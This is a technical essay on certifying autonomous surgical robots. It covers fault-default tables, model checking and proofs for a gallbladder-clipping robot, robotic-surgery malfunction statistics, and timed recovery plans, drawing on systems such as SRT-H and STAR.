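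For example, a robot that clips and cuts the cystic duct while an assistant holds the gallbladder might work in four phases: approaching the duct, clipping, cutting and leaving. Five yes-or-no signals indicate faults: lost mains power, a force on the duct above 1 newton, a lost camera picture, disagreement between the two sensors that measure the jaws, and a gallbladder that has moved more than 2 mm. The signals have 2⁵ = 32 combinations in each phase, which gives 128 cases in total. In four of these, one per phase, no signal is on, so there are 124 error cases.

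Suppose the designers begin with these rules:

| Rank | Condition | Default behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mains power lost | Lock the mechanical brakes |
| 2 | Force above 1 newton | Withdraw |
| 2 | Camera picture lost | Freeze |
| 3 | Jaw sensors disagree | Freeze |
| 4 | Gallbladder has moved | Withdraw while approaching or leaving; open the jaws while clipping or cutting |

The list passes the coverage test because every error case has a rule, but it fails the single-behaviour test because some cases have conflicting rules. If the power is on, the force is too high and the camera picture is gone, the robot must both withdraw and freeze. The other two signals can each be on or off, which gives four combinations in each of four phases, or 16 conflicting cases.

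Ranking the force rule above the camera rule, since a torn duct is worse than a lost picture, ensures that the robot always has one instruction. However, the robot cannot safely follow that instruction in 24 of the 32 cases that the force rule decides. In 16 of the 32, the camera picture is missing, so the robot would have to withdraw blind. The jaws surround the duct in 16 cases, so withdrawing would pull on it even harder. Eight cases have both problems.

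A better repair also changes the action. The robot holds a low force instead of withdrawing, which requires only the motors and the force sensor. Some of the resulting table looks like this:

| Phase | Signals on | First version | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching | Camera | Freeze | Freeze |
| Approaching | Gallbladder | Withdraw | Withdraw |
| Clipping | Gallbladder | Open the jaws | Open the jaws |
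| Clipping | Force | Withdraw | Hold a low force |
| Clipping | Force, camera | Conflict | Hold a low force |
| Cutting | Jaw sensors, gallbladder | Freeze | Freeze |
| Cutting | Force, camera, gallbladder | Conflict | Hold a low force |
| Clipping | Power, force | Lock the brakes | Lock the brakes |

For the fourth property, the designers need to rank the fallback behaviours. If the robot cannot withdraw or open its jaws, it holds a low force. If the force doesn't fall, the robot freezes, and if the arm drifts while frozen, the robot locks the brakes. If the brakes slip, the team removes the instrument by hand. The robot can only move down this list, so it cannot cycle between two failing behaviours.

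The last row of the table should still worry a certifier, because the power fails and the brakes lock while the jaws are pulling on the duct with more than 1 newton. All four properties hold, since locking the brakes is a unique and feasible default with a fallback, but the patient does not stay safe for long. The remedy is a hardware change, such as adding a battery that lets the motors relax the pull before the brakes engage. Checking the list can establish that the rules are consistent, but surgeons have to judge whether each entry is medically sound.

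The phases are also too coarse. If the gallbladder moves when the clip is half closed, opening the jaws may drop a bent clip into the abdomen. Dividing the clipping phase in two would solve this and raise the number of cases to 160.

Even this small example covers far more than the usual analysis of one fault at a time. Only 20 of the 124 error cases involve a single signal, and the other 104 involve two or more. Some combinations are very unlikely, but others have a common cause. For example, one damaged cable can disable both the camera and a jaw sensor. A certifier could trigger all 128 cases on a test bench in about 11 hours, at five minutes each.

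### How model checking searches every case

A table shows each case at a single moment, but during an operation faults appear and disappear while the robot is moving. Model checking, the exhaustive search that Fisher and colleagues discuss for the rules layer, also examines these sequences of events. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) write in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that the search either confirms that the requirement always holds or returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that violates it.

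Engineers write the requirement in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The rule about clips, for instance, becomes

□(scissors close → three clips are closed)

where □ means "at every moment". The checker begins with the starting state and lists every state that one step can lead to, such as the next phase or a new fault signal. It does the same for each of those and keeps a record of the states it has already visited. When no new states turn up, the search is complete. The gallbladder robot has 128 combinations of phase and signals, and in each it might be working normally, following one of five automatic behaviours or waiting for the team to remove the instrument. That makes at most 896 states, which a computer can search almost instantly, although the number of possible sequences has no limit.

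A search like this could find an error in how the robot returns to normal work. Suppose the gallbladder moves while the robot is clipping, and the robot correctly opens its jaws. The assistant then moves the gallbladder back, and the signal turns off. The robot resumes clipping and closes its jaws, but the duct has slipped out and something else may have slipped in. Every entry in the table is right, yet the sequence is dangerous because no rule covers the return to normal work. The designers could require the robot to stay in its default behaviour until the surgeon or a prepared recovery plan restarts it.

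Gleirscher (2019), in *Risk Structures*, reviews robotics research that adds warning states between the safe and catastrophic ones. Model checking determines whether the robot can reach a catastrophic state, and another algorithm finds the shortest series of interventions from each warning state to the nearest safe one. For the duct, a warning at 0.7 newtons would give the robot time to act before the pull reached the limit. Gleirscher also notes that a framework of if-then safety rules for a farm vehicle could benefit from a more formal treatment of conflicting responses, a problem the first version of the gallbladder rules also had.

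Model checking becomes harder as signals are added, because each additional yes-or-no signal doubles the number of cases. With four phases, 20 signals give about 4 million cases and 40 give about 4 trillion. Model checkers can group similar states, but designers usually have to simplify the model as well. When a full search is not feasible, engineers can use falsification, which looks for a violation without trying every possibility. Manganaris and colleagues call this a weaker guarantee, since failing to find an error does not prove that there is none.

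### Proofs about continuous motion

The signals are yes-or-no, but the robot's arm moves continuously and takes time to stop. Engineers call such a machine a hybrid system. It switches abruptly between modes, such as "approach" and "freeze", and moves according to equations within each mode. A computer cannot list all the system's states because the arm can be in infinitely many positions.

One solution is to compute with whole regions. The program starts from a box containing every possible starting position and works out a region that contains everywhere the instrument could be a moment later. It deliberately makes this region slightly too large. If the region never touches forbidden tissue, neither can the instrument. If the region does touch it, the result is inconclusive, and the program has to repeat the calculation more finely or show by another calculation that the instrument can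 reach the tissue.

*Formal Verification of Plans* (Muradore, Bresolin and colleagues, 2011) applied this kind of reachability analysis to a robot that punctures tissue with a needle. The force on the patient had to stay below a threshold except during the puncture, and the needle had to end inside the target region within a set time. The aim was to find how much uncertainty about the patient's position the plan could tolerate. *Formal verification of robotic surgery tasks by reachability analysis* (Bresolin, Geretti and colleagues, 2015) studied how measurement error and controller settings affect safety for the same task. *Formal verification of medical CPS* (Geraldes, Geretti and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach to a laser incision.

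Fiorini co-wrote the certification proposal and worked on all three studies, so his demand for defaults that people can know with certainty has a technical background. But a puncture is about the simplest task for a surgical robot, and the result depends on the equations for the tissue. For a certifier, the most useful product of this method is probably a list of limits, such as the largest measurement error at which the plan is still safe. The manufacturer can then test whether the real sensors stay within those limits.

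The other approach is a deductive proof, in which engineers derive safety from the equations and a computer checks every step. *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm* (Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues, 2013) uses this approach for an experimental robot for surgery at the base of the skull. The surgeon and the robot both hold the tool. Before the operation, the surgeon marks off the permitted space with flat virtual walls, called virtual fixtures, and the robot resists when the tool gets close to one.

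An earlier version of the controller kept the tool inside the walls in experiments, but near a wall it slowed movement in every direction, even away from the wall. The designers therefore wrote a new rule that slows only the part of the movement perpendicular to the wall. If v is the tool's velocity, d its distance from the wall, D the width of the slow zone and n an arrow of length 1 pointing from the wall into the permitted space, the corrected velocity is

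v′ = v − (1 − d/D)(v · n)n

At the edge of the slow zone, d = D and nothing changes. At the wall, d = 0 and the perpendicular part disappears, so the tool can only slide along the wall. If there are several walls, the controller applies the rule for each one in turn.

Kouskoulas and colleagues proved that applying the rules for each wall one after another is unsafe when two walls meet at an acute angle. Suppose a floor and a sloping ceiling meet at 30 degrees, and the surgeon pushes the tool horizontally into the corner at 10 mm per second. The floor rule changes nothing because the movement is parallel to the floor. The ceiling rule then makes the tool slide down along the ceiling, which at the corner carries it through the floor at about 4.3 mm per second. If the ceiling rule is applied first, the tool goes through the ceiling at about 3.8 mm per second. The designers had noticed an irregularity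 at acute angles but did not know what it would do in practice.

The second problem in the analysis was that the robot's computer could take up to 18.2 milliseconds to respond. At 100 mm per second, the tool travels 1.8 mm in that time, so it could cross a slow zone narrower than that before the controller reacted.

In their redesign, the controller predicts the tool's path over the next cycle and multiplies the whole velocity by a factor between 0 and 1. This can slow the tool but not change its direction, so the correction for one wall never pushes the tool through another. The proof covers any number of flat walls at any angle. It has 140 main cases and 156,024 steps, and a laptop checked it in 70 minutes. *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software*, a simpler companion article by Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides (2013), works through the proof for a single wall.

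The virtual walls are always active, not only after a fault, but their flaw is closely related to the conflict in the gallbladder rules. Rules that were correct individually were incorrect when combined. Testing might well have missed the flaw, because testers would have had to try the right combination of angle, position and direction.

A certifier would need to record the limits of the proof. The proof covers the design, not the finished program, and assumes that the tool starts in the permitted space and that the delay never exceeds the stated maximum. It also assumes that the walls stay where the surgeon put them, which is reasonable for a skull but not for a liver. A robot that never moved would satisfy the safety requirement, so someone still has to test whether the controller is useful. Ayub and Hasan (2017), in *Formal Probabilistic Analysis of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*,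 later added probabilities to the analysis of such controllers.

### How existing robots respond

When the da Vinci detects a system error, it stops and enters either a recoverable or a non-recoverable state. After a recoverable fault, the surgical team can clear the message and continue. After a non-recoverable one, they have to restart the robot or finish the operation another way. If an instrument has stopped with its jaws closed on tissue, staff can open them by hand with a release tool.

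This is essentially one default, freeze and hand over, for every phase of the operation. A robot that only copies the surgeon's hand movements can do little else, because its software doesn't record whether its jaws are holding an artery or nothing. An autonomous robot must track the phase to work at all, so it can choose a more suitable default if it has identified the phase correctly.

RAVEN II, an open research robot developed by American universities, can trigger such a stop from outside its main program. Its control software sends a regular pulse to a separate safety controller. If the pulse stops, the controller cuts the motor power and the brakes engage. The arms also brake when the operator lifts a foot from a pedal. Susan Jones, an engineering manager at a medical software firm, writes in an opinion piece for The Robot Report that this separation is needed because a program stuck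 in a loop would also disable a monitor running in the same process. The pulse only confirms that the program is running, so it cannot alone reveal that the program is sending the arm to the wrong place.

The simplest fallback needs as much scrutiny as the most sophisticated one. A recall notice listed by Beudamed, a website that collects such notices, concerns surgical systems that may have left the factory with a retaining pin still in the emergency brake, their final fallback. If the supporting column failed, the pin would keep the brake from engaging and the equipment could move uncontrolled.

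### Which malfunctions occur

The best-known figures come from Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2015), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*. They analysed 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013 in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of suspected problems with medical devices. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. A more recent review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, still treats the study as the most comprehensive source. The main categories were:

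| Malfunction | Reports | Injuries | Deaths | Operations converted to another technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 38 |
| Electrical sparks or burnt instrument covers | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 18 |
| Unintended instrument movement or failure to respond | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 93 |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 | 330 |
| Lost or blurred picture | 275 | 18 | 0 | 145 |

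The last two rows cover faults that the robot or the surgeon notices immediately and that lead to a stop. These faults made up only 7.4% of all reports but 59% of the conversions to another technique and 82% of the restarts. They seldom injured anyone. Sparks caused an injury in about 17% of the reports that mention them, compared with about 4% for system errors. A likely reason is that a burn was often the first sign of a spark, because the robot could not detect sparks and so had no default response to them.

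That comparison supports the idea of defaults only weakly, because the categories differ in many other ways. The figures also show how stopping can disrupt surgery, since 62% of the system errors ended in a conversion and 25% in a postponed operation. Gleirscher similarly notes that a car airbag can fail to inflate in a crash but can also inflate when nothing is wrong. A surgical robot that stops whenever the camera image flickers would pass all four tests for its rules and still expose patients to needless conversions.

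In 1,019 of the 9,382 reports of technical problems, the fault appeared before surgery began, and only 22 of those cases led to a conversion or a postponement. Finding a fault before the first incision is better than any default behaviour during the operation.

*Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) is the newest large analysis, covering 66,651 reports from an estimated 15.9 million da Vinci operations between January 2015 and June 2025. There were 420.1 reports per 100,000 operations, including 55.2 injuries, 3.1 deaths, 21.8 conversions and 2.1 abandoned procedures. The da Vinci SP, which works through a single incision, had almost 30 times the reported injury rate of the X and Xi models. Some of this gap may come from differences in the operations or in reporting habits, and Hsieh and Huang call for registries that follow patients prospectively.

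In *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) examined FDA reports on hip replacement robots from 2017 to 2021. Hardware failure during the operation accounted for 304 of 546 events.

Nobody can tell from these databases whether robots became safer between the two da Vinci periods. Alemzadeh and colleagues found about 83 injuries and deaths per 100,000 operations from 2007 onwards, and the newer figures add up to about 58. However, manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the earlier reports, reporting practices changed over time, and many reports contain too little detail to establish a cause. A report also does not mean that the robot caused the harm.

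Malfunctions may be severely under-reported. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* followed 295 operations with the Senhance robot and documented malfunctions in 3.4% of them, mostly in the console, monitor or camera. That is about eight times the rate of all da Vinci reports in MAUDE. The robots and definitions differ, so the comparison is rough, but minor malfunctions that the team fixes in a few minutes are probably never reported to the FDA. Data from the machines themselves would help. UroToday's *Robotic Surgery and Patient Safety* (2025) describes a study of 1,835,192 operations in 2022 that used the manufacturer's database to count alerts, abandoned procedures and conversions.

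For autonomous robots, the larger gap is that nearly all these reports concern machines that a surgeon was steering. A designer can learn from them how often cameras fail and cables break, but almost nothing about how often a robot would choose the wrong place for a clip.

### Errors nobody listed and faults the sensors miss

The four properties concern the error conditions on the list. Designers can make coverage complete on paper by adding a last rule, "in any other error, freeze", but freezing may be the wrong response to a problem nobody has thought of. Experience is also slow to reveal every possible error. Alemzadeh and colleagues reviewed 14 years of reports and had to put 5,026 of them, nearly half, in a category called "other", although most of these involved broken parts and few involved injuries.

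Gleirscher describes two ways to treat states that nobody has classified. The designers can allow everything except what they know to be dangerous, or forbid everything except what they know to be safe. He prefers to work with the first, because the second can forbid nearly everything. For an irreversible cut, though, the second seems better. The robot would cut only in states that the designers knew to be safe, and in all others it would stop before cutting and ask.

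*Modeling R^3 Needle Steering in Uppaal* (2022) applies model checking to flexible needles that must reach a target without piercing critical organs. In experiments with virtual and real needles, up to 100% of targets were reachable, depending on the needle and the surroundings. An earlier paper on the same problem, *Online Strategy Synthesis for Safe and Optimized Control of Steerable Needles* (2021), warns that a fixed model is inevitably incomplete and may lead to wrong behaviour during use. It proposes recalculating the strategy during the insertion, but then nobody can look up the robot's response in a table beforehand.

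A default behaviour also works only if the signal that should trigger it is reported. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci* (2026) describes a case in which it was not. After problems with a screw that drives the instrument in and out, the manufacturer introduced a test in 2022 to find bent screws before they broke. A software error prevented the test from alerting service technicians to the result, and arms that had failed it remained in clinical use. In November 2025 the company told hospitals to stop using the affected systems. The recall covers 219 units.

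The hardest case produces no fault signal. Suppose the robot's learned software mistakes the main bile duct for the cystic duct while the camera works, the force is low, the jaws respond and the gallbladder is still. This is one of the four cases in the table with no error condition, so the robot carries on and clips the duct. Only an independent check of the software's conclusion could flag the mistake as an error and trigger a default behaviour.

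## Recovery plans computed before the operation and adjusted during it

A default behaviour can keep a patient from getting worse for a while, but it leaves the operation unfinished. If a clip slips off the gallbladder's artery and the robot freezes, the artery keeps bleeding. As the second item on their list, Fiazza and Fiorini therefore ask for recovery plans calculated before the operation and adjusted during it. A recovery plan is a sequence of actions that brings an interrupted operation back to a state from which the team can continue it or end it safely.

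### The recovery cycle

Suppose the robot has just cut the artery, and the clips on the side that stays in the body slide off. A recovery would go through six steps:

1. The robot recognises the event. It has to tell arterial bleeding from oozing on the liver's surface, because the remedies differ.
2. It selects a stored plan. Here the plan might be to let go of the gallbladder, pinch the open end of the artery with the forceps, wait for a fresh clip and place it.
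3. It fits the plan to the patient. The stored version has no coordinates, so the robot fills in where the artery, the forceps and the neighbouring structures are now.
4. It tests the fitted plan in a quick simulation, to see whether the arm can reach the artery without touching the main bile duct or pulling too hard.
5. It executes the plan.
6. It confirms that the bleeding has stopped. If blood is still flowing, the robot needs another plan or a default behaviour.

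The robot must also work out where to resume, which *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey of robots that plan their own work, lists as part of recovery. If the robot returned to the step "cut the artery" after the new clip was on, it would look for a tube it had already cut, and might find a different one.

A recovery plan is useful only if the instruments it needs are at hand. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents the recordings used to train the SRT-H gallbladder robot. In that set-up, one arm did both the clipping and the cutting, so a person had to swap the clip applier for scissors before each cut. A slipped clip would matter most when the artery is cut, but the arm would then be holding scissors. The forceps on the second arm would have to hold the artery shut while an assistant refitted the clip applier.

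### What the robot has to record

To adjust a recovery plan during the operation, the robot needs a recent record of its instruments and the tissue. Hansen's team recorded images from the stereo endoscope's two cameras and from a small camera on each working instrument, along with the position and orientation of every instrument tip, the joint angles and the jaw opening, all 30 times a second. These data would be enough to locate the forceps and, if the view is clear, the artery. They do not include force, so a plan that limits pulling force would need another sensor.

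Some of the most useful data for recovery are recorded before anything goes wrong. For example, once blood covers an artery, the robot has to rely on its last clear image of the artery and the positions of the clips it placed. It also needs the number of clips used, the current phase of the operation and the surgeon's markings. The robot must be able to retrieve all this within a fraction of a second, whereas records kept only for later investigation can be slower to read.

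Timing errors between a robot's cameras and joint sensors cause errors in the instrument's estimated position. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that their cameras and joint sensors had no common hardware clock, so nobody can match a picture exactly to an instrument position. In their checks, the clipping arm's largest movement between two consecutive samples averaged 1.72 mm. If the picture and the joint data are one sample apart, the robot could therefore misplace the instrument by about 1.7 mm when the arm is moving fastest, which is a large error for a target a few millimetres wide.

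### The time condition

The whole cycle has to finish before the patient comes to harm:

t_detect + t_select + t_adjust + t_execute < T_harm

Adjustment includes the test, and execution includes the confirmation. The time to harm, T_harm, is measured from when the clip slips, even if the robot detects the slip later.

Suppose, for illustration, that the artery loses 1 ml of blood a second and that 20 ml is enough to hide its open end from the camera. The patient could lose half a litre before the blood loss itself became serious, which would take more than eight minutes. But the robot has only 20 seconds to carry out the stored plan, because the plan depends on seeing the artery. Closing clips blindly in pooled blood is a well-known way to injure the main bile duct, so a robot that continued past 20 seconds could cause worse harm than the bleeding.

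The SRT-H robot's planner checked the scene every 3 seconds, according to the article *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*. The failure detector for industrial robots described in *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) took 180 to 200 milliseconds per calculation. Ginesi and colleagues' logic-based planner took up to 1.78 seconds to find a sequence of actions.

| Step | Time | Origin of the figure |
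|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next look at the scene | Up to 3 s | SRT-H's planner |
| Calculate whether something is wrong | 0.2 s | Ajith and colleagues |
| Select a sequence of actions | 1.8 s | Ginesi and colleagues |
| Fit the movements and test them | 1 s | Illustrative |
| Move the forceps and pinch the artery | 6 s | Illustrative |
| Confirm that the bleeding has stopped | 2 s | Illustrative |
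| Total | 14 s | |

The robot meets its deadline with 6 seconds to spare. The sourced figures come from three different machines, only one of which worked on tissue, so the total illustrates the arithmetic and is not an estimate for any real robot.

Small design choices can use up the time margin. When Ginesi's planner was set to look for the best sequence, its longest planning time rose to 8.6 seconds, which would bring the total to 20.8 seconds. The forceps would close on the artery after 18.8 seconds, just before blood hid it, but the robot could not confirm by the deadline that the bleeding had stopped. Even with the faster setting, there would be no time for a second attempt. *Towards Agentic Robots* describes a drone planner that may retry only within a fixed budget, and a similar rule would suit this case, with a limit of one attempt. If that attempt failed and the surgeon then took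 half a minute to gain control and two minutes to clip the artery, the patient would have lost about 164 ml of blood, which is unpleasant but tolerable.

The order of the steps matters for the same reason. Once the forceps pinch the artery, the bleeding stops and the assistant can load a new clip without rushing. A plan that waited for the clip before pinching the artery would probably miss the deadline, however fast its software was.

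### Replanning with logical rules

Ginesi and colleagues built their planner for the peg-and-ring exercise, in which a robot must put coloured rings on pegs of the same colour. They described the task in answer set programming, a language in which engineers state facts and rules and a solver searches for a combination that satisfies them. The robot has six kinds of action: moving to a ring, moving to a peg, moving to a transfer point between the arms, grasping, releasing, and pulling a ring off a peg. Each action has a condition that must hold beforehand and an effect that holds afterwards. For example, an arm must be at a ring to grasp it, and afterwards the arm holds the ring. Further rules forbid grasping with a closed gripper or putting a ring on an occupied peg.

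The solver computes the order of the actions itself, using facts about the scene from the camera. It extends the plan one time step at a time until a sequence reaches the goal, so it finds the shortest one. While the robot moves, another module checks for specific failures: the camera no longer detects the ring, the ring has fallen, or something occupies the peg. If it detects one, it interrupts the movement and updates the facts, and the solver plans again from the new situation. If no action is possible, the solver reports that the goal is out of reach. This report is valuable to a certifier because it can trigger a default behaviour.

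The same scheme would work for the slipped clip. A rule could require a loaded applier and a pinched artery before placing a clip, and empty forceps before pinching the artery. If the forceps were still holding the gallbladder, the solver would add "release the gallbladder" at the start of the plan, without anyone having to foresee that detail.

A plan of this kind still needs movements. Ginesi's team used dynamic movement primitives, which are motion templates learned from human demonstrations. The template calculates the instrument's position x and its scaled velocity v from

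τv̇ = K(g − x) − Dv − K(g − x₀)s + K f(s)

τẋ = v

where a dot means the rate of change, x₀ is the starting point and g is the goal. The term K(g − x) acts like a spring that pulls the instrument towards the goal, and Dv acts like a brake. The function f(s) holds the shape of the demonstrated movement. The variable s starts at 1 and fades towards 0 as the movement goes on, following τṡ = −αs. At the start, the two terms with K and g cancel, so the instrument doesn't jump. Near the end, the learned shape has faded away and the spring alone brings the instrument to g. Because D is set to 2√K, it settles there without overshooting.

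To fit the template to a new situation, the robot needs to change only the start x₀, the goal g and τ, which sets the speed. It can keep changing g while it moves to follow a moving target. To steer around an obstacle, it adds a term that pushes the instrument away.

The equations guarantee that the movement ends at the goal, but not that the path avoids obstacles. In Ginesi's version, the template also rotates and scales with the line from start to goal. If a surgeon demonstrated a 40 mm movement that arches 10 mm over the duct, and the robot has to cover 80 mm, the arch becomes 20 mm high. If the liver is just above the demonstrated arch, the robot would hit it, even though the surgeon's movement did not.

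Three people of varying skill each performed the exercise five times with a research version of the da Vinci, which gave 120 examples of moving to a ring and 60 each of moving to a peg and to the transfer point. The robot then handled three arrangements of rings and pegs. It planned again after its first grasp of a yellow ring failed, and in a similar arrangement it recovered from a failed transfer between the arms. In another arrangement it temporarily placed a ring on a spare grey peg to free the one it needed, a step that was not written into the program. Planning took 0.11 to 0.13 seconds in the three arrangements and 1.78 seconds in the hardest case, where all four rings had to change arms.

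These are demonstrations, without a success rate over many trials. The task was also easier than surgery because the software located the pegs once at the start and assumed that they stayed put, which would not hold for anything in an abdomen. Still, this is the closest published match to what Fiazza and Fiorini asked for, because people can read the rules in advance and the delay in adjusting the plan has been measured.

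### Backup controllers with a proof

A stored plan cannot help if the robot has moved into a position from which no plan works. Engineers can prevent this with a simple backup controller that only has to bring the robot to a safe state. They prove that it succeeds from a known set of situations. A supervising program checks every action the main controller proposes and allows it only if the backup would still succeed afterwards.

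Let A be the set of acceptable states and S the set of safe states in which the backup can keep the robot once it has arrived. Let b(t) be the state t seconds after the backup takes over. The supervisor permits an action if, from the state it leads to,

b(t) ∈ A for every t from 0 to T, and b(T) ∈ S

If the condition fails, the supervisor rejects the action and starts the backup. The safety argument is that at each step, if the backup could succeed before the action, then either it still can afterwards or it runs instead and succeeds. The proof doesn't depend on the main controller, so the controller can be a neural network that nobody understands.

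As an illustration, suppose scissors approach the liver at v = 20 mm per second, the robot needs d = 0.05 seconds to react, and its brakes slow it by a = 200 mm per second every second. On a still liver, it needs a gap of

vd + v²/(2a) = 1 + 1 = 2 mm

But the liver may be rising towards the scissors at w = 10 mm per second as the patient breathes. The two then approach each other at 30 mm per second, and the backup has to stop the arm and reverse it until it retreats as fast as the liver rises. The gap becomes

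(v + w)d + (v + w)²/(2a) = 1.5 + 2.25 = 3.75 mm

The safe set changes as well. Scissors held still 1 mm above the liver are not safe, because the next breath would push the liver into them. The backup therefore has to end at a parking position that the liver does not touch as it moves with breathing.

The proof holds only while the assumption about w does, and a coughing patient could violate that assumption. Surgery is also a long task with a lot of physical contact, and *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park et al., 2026) concludes that formal support for such tasks is weak, although these methods are rigorous for machines whose motion engineers can model.

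A backup controller also can't stop an artery from bleeding. It only moves the arm to a parking position, so it complements a recovery plan rather than replacing it. The underlying idea may be more useful when applied to whole steps of the operation. The robot could refuse to cut the artery unless it could still recover from every foreseeable result of the cut. For a slipped clip, that would mean having free forceps within reach and a second clip applier loaded and ready. This would take almost no extra effort, and a certifier could check it by reading one rule.

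### STAR and learned self-correction

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), from Johns Hopkins University, is the best-known earlier attempt at autonomous soft-tissue surgery. Its task was to stitch two ends of intestine together. According to ASME's *Robot Performs Laparoscopic Surgery*, the team had done this on a stabilised tissue sample by 2016 and reported keyhole surgery on a live pig, under human supervision, in January 2022.

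STAR planned its stitches from a three-dimensional image and markers on the tissue that show up in near-infrared light. A hand-written state machine, a chart of permitted steps and the conditions for moving between them, controlled the order of steps. Engineers had to write every response into the chart themselves, which makes it easy to inspect but hard to extend. The Robot Report describes the result as a rigid plan in a highly controlled setting, and Axel Krieger, who led the work, compared it to driving along a carefully mapped route.

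His group's next robot, SRT-H, generates corrections during the operation instead of following a chart of recoveries. Its upper network takes the five latest endoscope images and produces an instruction for the current step, a corrective instruction, and a flag that selects one of the two. The lower network receives only the selected instruction and turns it into about two seconds of movement.

To teach the robot to correct itself, Kim and colleagues had the operator at the console deliberately put the instruments in a bad position, such as beside the gallbladder after a missed grasp, and then show how to get from there to a successful finish. About 5,155 of the roughly 18,300 demonstrations in the published data are recoveries of this kind, and they last under five seconds on average.

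ZME Science reports that the robot corrected itself about six times in each of its eight successful trials on pig gallbladders. Each trial had 17 steps, so the robot made roughly one correction for every three steps. Besides the case in which the clip applier reached for both tubes, the team filmed the clip applier overshooting and the robot missing a grasp of the gallbladder. The team also tested versions without corrective instructions and without the two-level structure, and concluded that the structure improved recovery from poor positions.

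The robot chose corrections less reliably than its perfect score suggests. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the upper network set the flag correctly in 95% of cases but chose the right one of 18 corrective instructions in only 70%. The robot could still succeed every time because a wrong nudge before a clip closes does little damage, and the network chooses again 3 seconds later. If each choice were independent and right 70% of the time, three wrong choices in a row would happen in 2.7% of cases and take 9 seconds. The choices are probably not independent, since the network may well misread a picture again if it has misread it once. In the bleeding example, 9 seconds would exceed the margin.

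*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that, in a preliminary comparison, SRT-H was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon, although it moved its instruments less and its movements were smoother.

The gaps in the staged mistakes matter more for certification. All the mistakes were badly placed instruments. No demonstration could begin with a spurting artery because the organs had no circulation. A clamp kept the bile in, and most practice clips had a disabled latch so that the team could reuse the tissue. In one filmed trial, the robot still performed well when red dye imitated blood, but the dye lay still, so the trial tested only whether the robot could handle the colour. The researchers also excluded about 10% of the tissues because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crosses the duct, and a surgeon would most expect to need a recovery plan in such cases.

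One research assistant, who was not a clinician, recorded about 95% of the recovery demonstrations. The robot's recoveries therefore mostly cover mistakes this person thought of making.

Surgical research in 2026 seems to have made more progress in avoiding and detecting failures than in recovering from them. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) addresses detection in robots like SRT-H. *SurgVIL* tested learned cutting of the duct or artery 20 times in each setting, including on gallbladders whose duct and artery had swapped places or were only partly exposed. Robots trained only on plastic models sometimes approached the wrong tube. Adding videos of real tissue raised the average success rate by 41.7 percentage points on normal gallbladders and by 23.3 points on abnormal ones. When a robot seemed likely to damage tissue, a person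 ended the trial and counted it as a failure, so the tests did not measure whether the robot could have recovered.

### Detection and recovery in industrial robots

Better measurements of the full cycle come from outside surgery. Ajith and colleagues, most of them at Siemens, trained a monitor that uses cameras to estimate which phase of the task a robot is in, whether something has failed and whether the task is complete. When the monitor reports a failure, a separate program starts a recovery that engineers defined in advance. They tested the system in 40 trials with a real two-armed robot that packs reels and 40 simulated trials of sorting tools.

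| | Real robot | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that occurred | 18 | 12 |
| Failures detected | 15 | 11 |
| Successful recoveries | 13 | 11 |
| False alarms that triggered a recovery | 0 | 0 |
| Trials completed | 35 of 40 | 39 of 40 |

On the real robot, 72% of failures ended in a successful recovery. Of the other five, three went undetected and two were detected but the recovery failed. A certifier who tested only the stored plans would have missed the undetected failures. The monitor also needs many examples of failure. When the team increased the labelled training recordings from about 50 to 100, the monitor's score for detecting failures on a separate test rose from 46% to 72%, while its recognition of phases hardly changed.

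Ajith's team points out that the monitor assigns one phase to the whole robot, so it can't represent two arms doing different things. This limitation would matter more in surgery. In the gallbladder operation, for example, one arm holds the tissue while the other clips.

The absence of false alarms is encouraging, because false alarms can trigger unnecessary recoveries and interrupt operations. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025), stored responses such as waiting a few seconds or moving to a new starting position raised a robot's success at reaching for a door handle from 0% to 75% in 20 disturbed trials. Some of the recoveries were unnecessary, because the robot's own movement blurred the image and triggered the fault detector. *Portable endovascular disposable robotic assistant (PEDRA) for image-guided peripheral endovascular interventions* reports that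 an oversensitive fail-safe on a robot for work inside blood vessels forced a change to manual control in five of the first ten procedures. After an update, the next ten had no malfunctions.

One way to detect failures is to have a learned robot propose several movements and to intervene if they disagree, but this check misses errors on which the proposals agree. *RESETTLE* (2026) uses this method and reports examples of such errors. In one case the robot placed butter outside the target basket, and in another it grasped the wrong object, although its proposals closely agreed both times. The same check would miss a surgical robot's error if the robot mistook the main bile duct for the cystic duct and its proposals agreed.

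### What a certifier could test

The certifier could start from the manufacturer's list of hazards and ask for a recovery plan, or a reason for not having one, for every foreseeable complication in each phase. For gallbladder removal, the list would include bleeding from the artery or the liver, a torn gallbladder, a leaking duct, a clip that closes badly and a clip dropped in the abdomen. Surgeons unconnected with the manufacturer should add to the list, because the SRT-H recordings depend heavily on one person. The percentage of complications with a plan would be a misleading measure, because lacking a plan for a dropped clip matters far less than lacking one for an open artery.

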